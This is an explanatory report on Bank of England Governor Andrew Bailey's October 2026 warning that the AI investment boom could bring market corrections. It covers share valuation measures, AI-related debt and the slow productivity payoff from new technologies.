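# Andrew Bailey's October 2026 warning that the AI boom could bring market shocks

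## What Bailey said and why the Bank of England watches AI

Andrew Bailey is Governor of the Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, which issues the currency, sets the country's main interest rate and works to keep its financial system running. On 1 October 2026 he told the BBC that the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) could bring shocks to financial markets and that the UK had to be ready for them. In the few years before, investors had bought stakes in AI companies and lent to them in the hope of large returns, and stock markets had come to value some of these companies at several trillion dollars. In the same interview, Bailey said AI could also bring economic growth.

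The warning and the hope are compatible, because a technology can make a whole economy more productive while many early investors lose money by paying too much or backing the wrong company. Bailey had made this point in December 2025, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. He said AI might well be the next general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes production across most of the economy, as electricity did, but that this did not mean every AI company would succeed.

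### The interview of 1 October 2026

Mitchell Labiak and Faisal Islam of the BBC asked Bailey whether an AI bubble could burst. A bubble is a rise in asset prices far beyond what the assets are likely to earn for their owners. Bailey did not use the word "bubble" in his answer, quoted by Dina (2026) in *‘Not everybody always wins’*: "You could see some correction of asset prices at some point." A correction is a marked fall in the prices of shares, bonds or other assets after a period of high prices.

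Bailey said the Bank was watching the money flowing into AI "very carefully". It expected "some shocks" to markets and had to make sure the financial system could withstand them. He added that everybody was "currently priced to be a winner" and cited Netscape, an early internet company that no longer exists, as a reminder that some of them will lose. He also saw "great potential to strengthen growth in our economies", as quoted in The News International's *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

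Read literally, this is a modest forecast. Bailey said that a correction could happen, but he gave no probability, no date beyond "at some point" and no size beyond "some". He did not say that prices would crash, that the leading AI companies would fail or that Britain would fall into recession. In December he had even contrasted today's big AI companies, which he said have positive cash flows, with the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, when investors bid up young internet companies whose shares then collapsed. He was firmer about shocks, which the Bank expects, but he did not say what kind he had in mind, and a shock can be anything from a bad week for technology shares to a freeze in lending. The headline in The News International refers to "severe market shocks", but the word "severe" appears in none of the remarks that the article quotes.

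A forecast this vague is hard to prove wrong and gives almost no help to an investor deciding when to sell. It is more useful to a central banker, who has to make sure that banks can survive a fall in share prices. For that job, knowing that a large fall is plausible and who would bear the losses matters much more than knowing the date.

### Shares, bonds, leverage and private credit

"Asset prices", in Bailey's answer, covers several things that behave differently when trouble comes.

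A share is part-ownership of a company. Its holder has a claim on future profits but no promise of getting any money back. The price is what buyers will pay today for profits they expect later, so it can fall within hours if they change their minds, even before the company's profits fall. Central bankers usually call shares "equity".

A bond is a loan that can be traded. The borrower, a company or a government, promises fixed interest and repayment on a set date. If a company fails, its bondholders have a claim on what remains before its shareholders do. Bond prices and yields move in opposite directions, so a rise in yields means that existing bonds have lost value. Someone who pays £100 for a bond with £5 of interest a year earns a yield of 5 per cent. If the price drops to £80, the next buyer gets the same £5, a yield of 6.25 per cent. UK government bonds are called gilts. Investment-grade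 bonds come from borrowers that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.

Private credit consists of loans that funds and other non-banks make directly to companies. These loans do not trade on public markets, so outsiders cannot use a daily price to spot a borrower in difficulty.

Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own funds would buy. An investor who puts in £20 and borrows £80 can buy £100 of shares. A 10 per cent fall in the shares then costs £10, half of the investor's own money. A 20 per cent fall wipes out the full £20, and any further loss could fall on the lender. Hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds for professional investors, often invest this way.

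Two American companies in the car trade defaulted on their debts in 2025, and the Bank found much the same faults behind each failure: high leverage, careless lending standards and financing too complicated for outsiders to understand. Bailey said at the time that "alarm bells" were ringing. Neither company had anything to do with AI, but the Bank was interested in what the defaults revealed about lending in general, at a time when AI companies were about to borrow a great deal.

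### The Bank's two jobs, and Bailey's second one

Two committees divide the Bank's main work. The Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, the interest rate that influences what households and companies pay to borrow, and aims to keep inflation at 2 per cent a year. In September 2026 it held the rate at 3.75 per cent, according to the Bank of England's *Bank rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026).

Bailey's warning falls under the Bank's other job, financial stability, which means the ability of the financial system to keep providing payments, credit and insurance through shocks. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which is in charge of this job, identifies risks to the UK financial system and acts to reduce them, for instance by setting how much extra capital banks must hold against losses. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) describes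 the aim as a system able to "absorb rather than amplify shocks". Bailey and nine other members attended that meeting, along with a non-voting Treasury official. The committee meets about once a quarter and publishes a record each time. Twice a year it also publishes a longer assessment, the Financial Stability Report (FSR).

That aim does not require the FPC to hold share prices up. The committee can accept a steep fall that costs shareholders money if lenders stay sound and markets stay open, but it would be failing in its aim if even a smaller fall stopped banks from lending.

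AI came up in the FPC's discussions chiefly in connection with the American stock market. By October 2025 the five largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, made up close to 30 per cent of its value, the highest share in 50 years. Anyone who held the whole index, as many savers do through their pensions, was therefore heavily exposed to a few technology companies. The FPC judged the risk of spillovers to Britain to be material, because the UK is an open economy with a global financial centre. It also noted that share prices could do better than expected as well as worse.

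The Bank also has a stake in AI doing well. In a speech published on 21 May, Bailey (2026) attributed Britain's slow growth since the financial crisis to the legacy of that crisis, to shocks such as Covid and wars, and increasingly to slower population growth. He thought AI was the most likely way to raise growth, but cautioned that the gains might take time. He still puts stability first, telling a House of Lords committee, "We won't get growth if we don't have financial stability," as quoted in City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI*. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025), the FPC reasons that lenders in a stable system ask for less extra return to cover risk, so borrowing costs less and companies have more reason to invest for the long term.

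Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors the global financial system for the G20, a group of large economies. The FSB cannot impose rules on its members, but its chair can tell finance ministers and central bank governors what worries him. On 31 August 2026, while the ministers were meeting in North Carolina, news agencies reported a letter in which Bailey did so. The letter was two pages long, according to Scottish Financial News' *Andrew Bailey warns AI bubble could trigger global market crash*.

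In his letter, Bailey listed "stretched" pricing of AI investments alongside heavy government borrowing and weaknesses in private credit. His main fear was that one large shock, or a few together, would trigger all of these risks at once. He wrote that the debt behind the AI boom could "amplify a future market correction", a passage quoted in City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)*. He also warned of the danger advanced AI poses to cyber security, and said that several jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the release of such models.

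Bernama's *Bank Of England Governor*, an agency report, also quotes the letter's warning that markets remained vulnerable to a "potentially disorderly correction". That is stronger than anything Bailey told the BBC a month later. In a disorderly correction, buyers withdraw and prices drop in jumps, whereas in an orderly one sellers still find buyers at somewhat lower prices.

### How the warning grew

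The interview came a year into a run of warnings from Bailey and the Bank.

- 2 October 2025: The FPC judged that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. Share prices looked stretched to it on several measures, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI.
- December 2025: In the FSR the Bank brought in debt. It expected trillions of dollars of borrowing to fuel AI's growth over the next five years, so that a fall in prices could mean losses on loans too, the BBC reported.
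- 8 February 2026: Bailey warned of "complacency" in markets and said that hopes of AI-driven gains in productivity (output per worker or per hour worked) "could be disappointed", according to Yahoo Finance's *Beware AI bubble if productivity boom fails to deliver, warns Bailey* (2026).
- 27 March 2026: Conflict in the Middle East had driven up energy prices and government bond yields. The FPC now thought it likelier that several weaknesses would cause trouble together, as it explained in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).
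- Early June 2026: Bailey told the Lords committee that investors "could overvalue the whole thing" and that everybody was "currently priced to be a winner". His deputy Sarah Breeden had told the BBC that she expected "an adjustment at some point", City AM noted.
- 7 July 2026: The FPC reported a substantial increase in leverage in equity markets in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for July. It added that frontier AI, the most capable models available at a given time, had increased cyber risks.
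- 31 August 2026: Bailey's FSB letter took the warning to the G20, with AI borrowing as something that could make a correction worse.
- 30 September 2026: The likelihood that linked weaknesses in the system would crystallise "has risen", the FPC concluded in a record quoted by Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*. It put AI-related debt issued so far that year at about $450 billion, and on the same day Bailey published an essay on the control of frontier AI.
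- 1 October 2026: Bailey told the BBC that a correction could come and that the Bank expected "some shocks".
- 9 November 2026: Lecturing at the University of Zurich, Bailey said that AI investment was helping to explain why UK activity had held up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). He saw a risk to stability if markets overvalued the returns, if profits came late or if the public lost trust in the technology.
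- 26 November 2026: In the next FSR the Bank turned to the scale, breadth and opacity of AI financing. Stress in one market had become likelier to spread to another, it said, as reported in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

Over these fourteen months, the Bank's concern shifted from share prices that rested on optimism towards the borrowing behind them and the links between markets. Not all of the added alarm is about AI. When the FPC said in September that the danger had risen, it pointed to government bond yields at levels unseen since 2008 and also took into account the renewed conflict in the Middle East. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that the FPC also described market adjustments so far as "mostly gradual" and said the system had coped.

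Bailey's own language hardly changed. In December 2025 he said not everybody was going to win. In the BBC interview, he repeated almost word for word his remark to the Lords four months earlier about everybody being priced as a winner. The interview is therefore poor evidence that he had grown more pessimistic over the summer, though it brought his existing view to a much larger audience.

In the week before the November FSR, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US index heavy with technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion in market value, and then regained some of it. Bailey never said how large a correction he had in mind, so it is impossible to tell whether this was it. The Bank found that some hedge funds had amplified the recent swings by cutting back their borrowing, but that the effect on other markets was limited. The system therefore behaved roughly as the FPC wants. But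 one bad week is a mild test of the system, and the Bank expects a more severe shock to spread further, possibly to government bonds.

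## How share prices come to depend on AI expectations

The companies in a share index can lose trillions of dollars of market value in a week without losing any customers, because investors have lowered their estimates of future profits. Most of the profits expected from AI companies are far in the future, so a small change in expectations about AI can move share prices a lot.

### What a share is worth

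A share entitles its owner to future payouts, mainly dividends. A pound due next year is worth less than a pound today because the owner has to wait for it and may never get it. Investors therefore discount future payouts, reducing each one according to the yearly return they require for waiting and bearing the risk. If they require 8 per cent a year, £1 due in ten years is worth about 46p today.

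The value of the share is the sum of all its discounted payouts. Call next year's payout D, the required return r and the yearly growth of payouts g. If growth continues at the same rate for ever, the sum is

D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

As long as g is smaller than r, this endless series adds up to

price = D/(r − g)

If a company will pay £3 a share next year, with r at 8 per cent and g at 5 per cent, each share is worth £3/0.03, or £100. If investors lower their estimate of g to 4 per cent, the share is worth £3/0.04, or £75, a fall of 25 per cent even though next year's payment is still £3.

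The loss is so large because the gap between r and g was already narrow. If a slower-growing company's payouts grow at 2 per cent, a £3 payout makes the share worth £50, and taking one point off growth lowers that to about £43, a loss of 14 per cent. The same cut in expected growth therefore causes a larger percentage loss when the share price already assumes fast growth. In the £100 example, the first ten years of payouts account for only about a quarter of the price. The rest depends on later payouts, and little is known about what the AI industry will look like by the late 2030s.

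The fall in a share's price also depends on how long investors expect a disappointment to last. If growth slows to 4 per cent for ten years and then returns to 5, the £100 share loses only about 8 per cent. So a poor year does limited damage while investors still expect growth to recover. Delayed profits also lower the price, because investors discount them for longer.

Prices can also fall when the required return, r, rises. Moving r from 8 to 9 per cent takes the £100 share to £75, the same as the cut in growth did. The required return is roughly the yield on safe government bonds plus an equity risk premium, the extra return investors want for holding shares instead. By November 2026 government bond yields had reached near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, according to the Bank of England. The Bank thought demand for capital from AI investment might be adding to the upward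 pressure on real (after-inflation) interest rates. If so, the spending meant to raise g also raises r, which offsets part of any gain in share prices.

The formula is too simple to value an actual company, because no company can outgrow the economy for ever and many AI companies pay small dividends or none. Analysts usually forecast profits year by year and apply such a formula only to the distant years. But those years often account for a large part of the estimated value, so the estimate is still sensitive to the formula's inputs.

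The Bank of England's July report explained that growth forecasts for AI companies depend on several assumptions. The industry has to obtain enough chips, electricity and water for its data centres. AI has to become accurate and cheap enough for businesses to use widely, and lenders and shareholders have to keep supplying money. If any of these assumptions failed, the forecasts for many companies would fall at once. Progress in AI can also hurt share prices. Early in 2026, new models led investors to doubt whether some software companies' businesses would last.

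### How the Bank measures high prices

Nobody can observe g, so the FPC compares share prices with things it can observe.

The simplest measure is the price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's profit per share. A forward ratio uses the profit that analysts forecast for the coming year. The Bank of England reported that the S&P 500 stood at 25 times forecast profits in October 2025. That was high by historical standards but below the levels of the dotcom bubble.

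The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, divides the price by average profits over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation, so that one boom year or recession does not distort the result. Its inverse is an earnings yield. A CAPE of 40 means $2.50 of average yearly profit for every $100 of shares, a yield of 2.5 per cent. In October 2025 this yield was close to its lowest in 25 years and comparable to its level at the dotcom peak. American shares were about as expensive as in 2000 relative to past profits, but cheaper than in 2000 relative to the profits analysts expected.

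The FPC also tracks the excess CAPE yield, a rough gauge of the equity risk premium. It is the earnings yield minus the yield on government bonds after inflation. If shares yield 2.5 per cent and government bonds yield 2 per cent after inflation, shareholders get only half a percentage point extra for the risk, unless profits grow well beyond their past average. Using data up to 25 June 2026, the Bank of England found that this gap was still shrinking towards levels not seen since the dotcom bubble.

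CAPE makes fast-growing companies look expensive. Suppose a company earned £1 a share for seven years and then £2, £4 and £8. At £160, its shares would cost 20 times the latest year's profit, which is not extravagant, but 76 times the ten-year average. A market full of such companies will have an alarmingly high CAPE even if the growth is real and lasting.

For that reason the forward-looking version of the excess yield, which uses profits forecast three years ahead, is better evidence of high prices. It was also near historic lows in June 2026, even though analysts had recently raised their forecasts. When the FPC excluded the 30 S&P 500 companies most affected by AI, the excess CAPE yield for the rest was still around its lowest since 2007. Hopes for AI therefore only partly explain why American shares are expensive.

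Index concentration is the share of an index's value that lies in a few companies or one sector. AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500's value by late June 2026, up from about a quarter at the end of 2022. The Bank took its list of AI companies from the holdings of AI-focused investment funds, so that half includes large companies that also earn a great deal from advertising, shopping or office software. Since the S&P 500 accounts for around half the value of the world's listed shares, these companies make up about a quarter of the world total. If their shares fell by 30 per cent and other share prices stayed the same, the S&P 500 would fall by 15 per cent and world share prices by 7 or 8 per cent.

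Concentration rose because AI shares rose faster than other shares. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained 97 per cent between the start of 2026 and late June, compared with a rise of about 10 per cent in the S&P 500 since December. In July the FPC expected large AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to sell shares to the public, which could increase concentration further.

The concern persisted after AI shares swung in the autumn. The European Central Bank named high AI valuations among the threats to the euro area on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). On 26 November, the Bank of England still counted the pricing of risky assets among the financial system's vulnerabilities.

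### Ten companies and two prizes

Bailey complained that everybody is "currently priced to be a winner." These measures cannot isolate this pricing mistake, because each company's price may look reasonable on its own even when the prices taken together do not.

Suppose ten companies compete in a new industry. Two will end up worth £100 billion each, and the other eight will be worth nothing. Investors give every company a 50 per cent chance of winning, so each one costs £50 billion and all ten cost £500 billion. Whichever two win, the ten will together be worth £200 billion, so someone who bought them all loses 60 per cent, even if the technology works as promised.

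An investor in one of these companies may have good reasons for putting its chance of winning at 50 per cent. The mistake appears only when the chances are added up, because ten chances of 50 per cent imply five winners. With two winners, the average chance is 20 per cent and the average fair price is £20 billion.

The £500 billion could still be justified if there were five winners instead of two, or if each of the two prizes were worth £250 billion. People who agree about what AI can do may therefore disagree about AI shares, because they expect profits to be split differently among companies. Bailey did not estimate the number of winners or the size of the prizes, so his remark is a reasonable suspicion, but nobody can use it to calculate by what percentage prices are too high.

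The example also simplifies the competition. Nvidia sells chips. Hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet that run very large data centres, buy those chips and rent out computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the use of AI models. A chipmaker, a hyperscaler and a model developer can all succeed at once, so there could be well over two winners. But bad news about one company can also lower profit forecasts for all of them, because their businesses are linked. The Bank of England pointed out in July that spending by five large technology companies provides revenue for chipmakers and data-centre builders, while the resulting capacity supports the model developers.

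Investors might leave such a mistake uncorrected for a long time. In *The world today*, a speech to a conference of emerging economies on 8 February, Bailey (2026) gave reasons why markets had stayed fairly calm despite tariffs and wars. One was "fear of missing out", backed by arguments that "this time is different", for instance because of AI's expected effect on productivity. A fund manager who avoids a rising sector falls behind competitors and may lose clients years before any fall in prices. Buying can therefore be safer for the manager, even at a price they privately doubt.

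Bailey gave no data for this diagnosis, and fear of missing out is hard to distinguish from well-founded confidence because both raise prices. The best support in the Bank's work is its observation in July that money from ordinary savers may have added momentum to the rise. Bailey called himself a "realistic optimist" about what AI and robotics could do for productivity. His much-quoted warning that AI's productivity gains could disappoint came from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) list of risks, and he thought the list was fair.

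### When AI gets cheaper

Even a company that beats its rivals in AI may find that the market is worth less than expected. If competition and better engineering cut the price of a given AI capability by 90 per cent a year, a task that costs £1 today would cost 10p in a year and 1p in two.

A company that kept selling the same capability would have to sell ten times as much each year to keep its revenue level. It can avoid this by offering a better model that customers will pay more for, but once competitors catch up, it has to improve its model again. Open-weight models make this harder. Anyone can download and run them, so any business with suitable computers can sell their use without having paid to develop them. According to Morningstar, the Bank noted in November that they could run more cheaply than proprietary models, although it was concerned about attackers rather than profit margins.

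When AI gets cheaper, the clearest gains go to its users. Sellers of chips and computing power also gain if people respond by using far more AI. That is plausible, because the Bank of England warned in July that long, complicated tasks might be too expensive for widespread use unless AI gets cheaper. But a technical breakthrough could also reduce how much computing AI needs, which the FPC listed in October 2025 as a risk to valuations, along with stronger competition. Companies that sell AI could therefore lose value for their shareholders even as AI becomes more valuable to the economy.

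### The Netscape comparison

Bailey's example of a market leader that lost its position contains a mistake. Dina reports that he told the BBC, "Google was not the first market leader in internet search. It was Netscape." Netscape led in web browsers, not search. The early leaders in web search were Yahoo, which began as a hand-compiled directory, and search engines such as Lycos, Excite, Infoseek and AltaVista.

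The correction somewhat strengthens his point. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998, when all of those services were already running, and the company did not sell shares to the public until 2004. An investor who bought every listed search company in 1999 would have missed the eventual winner. In the example of the ten companies, the winner can be an eleventh whose shares are not yet for sale.

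Netscape's history is a better warning about falling product prices than about search. Its browser dominated the market in the mid-1990s. Microsoft then included its browser, Internet Explorer, with the Windows operating system at no extra charge, and in January 1998 Netscape stopped charging for its browser too. Browsers became as widespread as anyone had hoped, but companies could no longer make much money selling them. America Online bought Netscape in 1999 with its own shares, so Netscape's shareholders did not lose everything, although Bailey's "It doesn't exist" might suggest they did.

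This history is also somewhat reassuring for shareholders in today's largest technology companies. Microsoft was already rich when it beat Netscape, and it could afford to give its browser away because it earned its money elsewhere. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are in a similar position now.

The Nasdaq Composite peaked in March 2000, lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002 and regained its old peak only in 2015. By then the internet had changed daily life about as much as the enthusiasts of 1999 had predicted, but they had still paid too much for the shares.

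### The case that prices are justified

Some AI companies make enormous profits, whereas many dotcom companies made none. The Bank of England said that strong earnings at US technology companies helped to lift the market in 2025, and that good earnings news explained part of the rise in AI shares in 2026. Large profits can make even a huge market value look moderate. If a chipmaker worth $5 trillion earns $250 billion a year, its shares cost 20 times its profit, compared with 25 times for the S&P 500 as a whole in October 2025. A buyer could justify paying 20 times profit without expecting extraordinary growth.

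The chipmakers' largest customers are strong companies too. The Bank of England noted in July that most of the hyperscalers have low debt ratios and credit ratings of AA- or higher. That gives their lenders protection that lenders to the typical dotcom start-up did not have.

Some well-placed people have defended the boom. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, part of the US central bank, said in October 2025 that she did not see many signs of a financial bubble, according to Axios' *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't* (2025). Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos spoke of a kind of "industrial bubble" at about the same time but said the investment would be worth it, according to Fortune (2025). On 23 November 2026, Bella Albrecht of Morningstar, which rates and reports on shares, listed two chip-industry companies, TSMC and Applied Materials, as significantly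 undervalued.

None of the three quite defends AI share prices as a whole in late 2026. Daly and Bezos spoke before semiconductor shares nearly doubled in the first half of the year. Bezos was also defending investment in AI, which can benefit society even if investors lose money. Albrecht's list covers particular shares, and she published it just after a sharp fall had made many of them cheaper.

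Kristalina Georgieva, head of the IMF, took the opposite view to Daly's in the same month. Axios reported her as saying that valuations were heading towards levels seen during the internet boom 25 years earlier, and that a sharp correction could drag down economic growth. Her comparison is fair for prices relative to past profits, as the FPC's figures show, but it does not refute the argument based on today's earnings.

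Nvidia makes most of its money from chips for data centres, so its profits come largely from other companies' investment spending. If AI earns those customers less than they hope, they will order fewer chips, and Nvidia's current profits will fall along with its expected growth. A share price of twenty times earnings is therefore low only if those earnings last. High profits are also a strong incentive for competitors to enter the market and for customers to design their own chips.

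Large profits do not keep a share price steady. Investors who already expected excellent results have little reason to pay more for the shares when those results are published. Nvidia led the swings in AI shares in the weeks before the Bank's November report, according to Morningstar.

Profits are also spread unevenly across the industry. In July the Bank of England showed that the free cash flow of the five largest hyperscalers, the cash left after they pay for their investments, was falling and that analysts expected it to fall further. These companies can wait longer than most for a return on their spending, but Nvidia's sales depend on their willingness to keep spending in the meantime.

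## When AI's economic payoff might arrive

The largest technology companies can afford to wait for a return on their AI spending, but nobody knows how long that will take. Bailey treats the timing as a separate question from whether the technology works. In November 2025 he said AI's future returns were uncertain but its potential was not really in doubt, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey* (2025).

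### Too small, too late or not trusted

In early October 2026, Bailey cautioned that AI might contribute less to the economy than financial markets expected, and might take longer to do so, according to the Russian trade outlet ServerNews (*Банк Англии призвал не ждать скорой экономической выгоды от ИИ*, 2026). The FPC had noted at its September meeting that forecasts of economic growth depend partly on AI raising productivity a lot. Doubts about AI could therefore move the prices of government bonds as well as technology shares.

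Bailey described what could go wrong with the AI boom in a Zurich lecture on 9 November that was mainly about central bank independence. He said investors might overestimate the returns even if AI proves useful, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The returns might also be as large as investors hope but come late, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies. He repeated his point about rivals all being priced as winners and said the public might lose trust in AI.

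A loss of trust could hurt AI companies even when the technology is ready and customers can afford it. After a serious accident, hospitals and banks might stop using AI systems, or governments might restrict them, and careful AI companies would lose sales along with careless ones. Bailey thought asset values could suffer until companies and authorities had dealt with the cause. He saw public trust as a link between AI companies' commercial success and public policy. He wanted developers to test models more before and after release, and incidents to be better reported and investigated.

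Bailey did not say that a bubble had formed. "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science," he said, EconoTimes reported. One reason is that investors cannot at first tell late profits from profits that will never come. If AI profits in 2028 are half of what analysts forecast, investors will not know whether the other half will arrive in 2031 or not at all. Some will assume it will never arrive and sell, so share prices can fall further than a delay alone would justify.

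### What a three-year delay costs

Delaying profits reduces their value today, even if everyone knows the delay is temporary. If investors require a return of 8 per cent a year, £100 of profit due in five years is worth £100/1.08⁵ today, or about £68. If the same profit is due in eight years, it is worth £100/1.08⁸, or about £54, which is 21 per cent less.

A three-year delay cuts the value of a future profit by the same percentage whether the profit was originally due in two years or in twenty. At a required return of 8 per cent, the delay divides the value by 1.08³, or about 1.26. A higher required return makes the loss larger, so an investor who wants 12 per cent a year from a risky young company loses 29 per cent of the value.

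An established company's share price would fall less, because only some of its profits depend on AI. Suppose half of the price reflects future AI profits and the other half reflects an existing business in advertising or office software. A three-year delay to the AI profits then cuts the price by about 10 per cent. The share price of a company that sells only AI could fall by the full 21 per cent, and by more if the company had to keep paying for staff and computing power during the delay.

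Delay can also turn a sound investment into a bad one. Suppose a company could earn 8 per cent a year elsewhere but instead spends £60 million on a data centre that will earn a single profit of £100 million after five years. That profit is worth £68 million today, so the company comes out £8 million ahead. If the profit takes eight years, it is worth only £54 million today, and the company would have done better to invest elsewhere. Real data centres earn money gradually, but a chip that becomes obsolete before enough customers arrive never earns what its buyer expected.

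### Steam, electricity and the J-curve

Bailey expects a delay because earlier technologies took decades to raise growth. In *Can AI make cutlery?*, his May speech in Sheffield, Bailey (2026) said that steam power made its major contribution to growth eight decades after James Watt's first engine. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electricity did not meaningfully boost productivity growth for another four decades. The gains from computers were also slow to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

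The economic historian Paul David explained the case of electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners had to crowd the machines around the shaft, often on several floors. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some energy, but the work went on much as before.

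The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this meant building new factories, and an owner whose steam-driven factory still ran well had little reason to replace it. Engineers, architects and workers also had to learn new methods. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories.

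Economists call such changes complementary investments, and a technology needs them to deliver its full economic benefit. Bailey says that without them, an invention can even expand the old way of working. Early nineteenth-century innovations in Sheffield, for example, enlarged the traditional home-based craft industry. A company that uses AI to write the same reports faster for the same meetings is much like the factory owner who kept the belts. Bailey expects the most meaningful gains to come from wholly new products and activities.

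Productivity can even appear to fall during this period. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled the effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose 100 workers produce £10 million of goods a year, and their employer takes ten of them off production to redesign the business around a new technology. Output drops to £9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The ten have created a better way of working, but national statistics mostly leave out its value because nobody has sold it.

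Later, all 100 workers use the new methods and produce £12 million. Measured productivity has now jumped by a third from its low point, although it is only 20 per cent above where it started. On a graph the line dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. The statistics understate progress in the early years and overstate it afterwards. By the three economists' estimate, these hidden investments were large in the computer age. Counting the ones tied to research, software and hardware put US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 per cent above the official level. (They used total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together.)

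Bailey thinks AI may well be in this experimental phase, and said he was certainly in it himself. The J-curve is a limited defence of AI investment because failed investments can also lower productivity at first. If the ten workers had wasted their time, output would also have dropped to £9 million. Weak productivity figures in the first few years therefore do not show whether a payoff is coming.

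### What British companies have gained so far

UK output per worker has recently risen by around 1.5 per cent a year, faster than the 1 per cent that the Monetary Policy Committee assumes as a trend, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November. It is hard to tell how much of this growth is due to AI.

National statistics are too imprecise to detect AI's effect on productivity. In September the Office for National Statistics (ONS) announced a new way of measuring hours worked, because fewer people were answering its labour survey and those on holiday were especially unlikely to answer. The old method had made Britons appear to work longer hours than they did, and so to produce less per hour. Under the new method, output per hour grew by close to 1 per cent a year between 2009 and 2024, compared with the earlier estimate of 0.5 per cent. That correction of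 about half a percentage point a year is several times larger than any effect of AI that the Bank has found.

The Bank therefore asked companies directly through its Decision Maker Panel, a regular survey of finance chiefs and other senior managers at UK businesses with ten or more employees. The AI findings are also part of an international research project, *Firm Data on AI* (Heaton, 2026, *Half a per cent in three years*). The managers estimated that AI had raised productivity by around 0.5 per cent over three years, an average of about 0.17 per cent a year. The Bank put AI's contribution since early 2024 at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Carl Heaton, a technology adviser in Sheffield, gives the example of a small business team that handled 200 jobs a month three years ago and now handles about one more because of AI.

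On these figures, AI accounts for roughly a tenth of recent productivity growth. The Bank attributes much of the rest to companies' changing need for staff. In 2022 and 2023, when workers were hard to find, many companies kept more people than they needed. Since early 2024 they have hired fewer, while output has continued to grow. Increases in the minimum wage and in employers' payroll taxes may also have removed some low-paid jobs, which raises average output per worker without making anyone more productive. Neither process can keep raising output per worker indefinitely.

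Comparisons between industries support the Bank's reading. Productivity growth has picked up in shops, hotels and restaurants, which have relatively little exposure to AI. It has also picked up in information and communication, which is highly exposed, but the rate is no higher than the industry's average before Covid. If AI were behind most of the national improvement, productivity should have grown faster in the industries that use it most than in the others.

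The estimate of 0.5 per cent is still uncertain because managers have to guess how productive their companies would have been without AI, and few companies run the experiments needed to find out. Managers may miss time that employees save by using AI on their own initiative, or exaggerate the benefit of software they chose to buy. The Bank notes that companies in other countries report similar gains, but those companies may be making the same errors.

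A three-year average can also hide a recent acceleration. If nearly all of the gain came in the past twelve months, AI would now be adding close to 0.5 points a year, about three times the average rate. The average includes 2023 and 2024, when companies had much weaker models, so the survey is a better guide to the early years of adoption than to the present.

The same managers expect much more from AI in the three years ahead: a boost to annual productivity growth of about 0.9 percentage points, roughly five times its average contribution so far. Around half of that would come from faster output growth and the other half from slower employment growth. They report almost no effect on employment yet, although the Bank's regional staff hear that AI makes companies less likely to hire or to replace people who leave.

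The Monetary Policy Committee does not include that prediction in its central forecast, in which productivity growth falls back to 1 per cent. It treats a larger gain from AI as a possibility that has become more likely. If the managers are right and nothing else changes, growth would be nearly 2 per cent a year, closer to the 2.4 points a year that productivity contributed before the financial crisis, by Bailey's figures.

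### Spending comes before productivity

AI has done little for productivity so far, but spending on it is already supporting the UK economy. Bailey said this in Zurich without giving an estimate, but the Bank of England had published one four days earlier. Its staff added up the output of three industries: publishing, which includes the development of AI software; computer programming and consultancy; and information services, which include data centres. After allowing for these industries' usual growth, they attributed just under a fifth of the growth in gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces) since the start of 2026 to new AI activity.

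The Bank expects GDP at the end of 2026 to be about 2.2 per cent higher than a year earlier. If AI's share stays the same, it will have supplied about 0.4 percentage points of that. This estimate could be too high, because much of what programmers and publishers do has nothing to do with AI, or too low, because the three industries do not include data centre builders.

This contribution is larger than the 0.1 to 0.2 points a year from productivity because it includes the output of firms that develop and install AI. When an insurer pays a consultancy £1 million to install an AI system, the consultancy's output goes up this year, whether or not the insurer handles more claims. The productivity gain begins only when the insurer's own staff get more done. The Bank judges that the current boost comes mainly from developing and installing AI, with little yet from its use elsewhere in the economy.

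A boost from spending is also harder to sustain. AI spending keeps GDP up if companies spend the same amount each year, but it adds to growth only if they spend more. A productivity gain lasts without rising spending, because the insurer's staff go on handling the extra claims every year.

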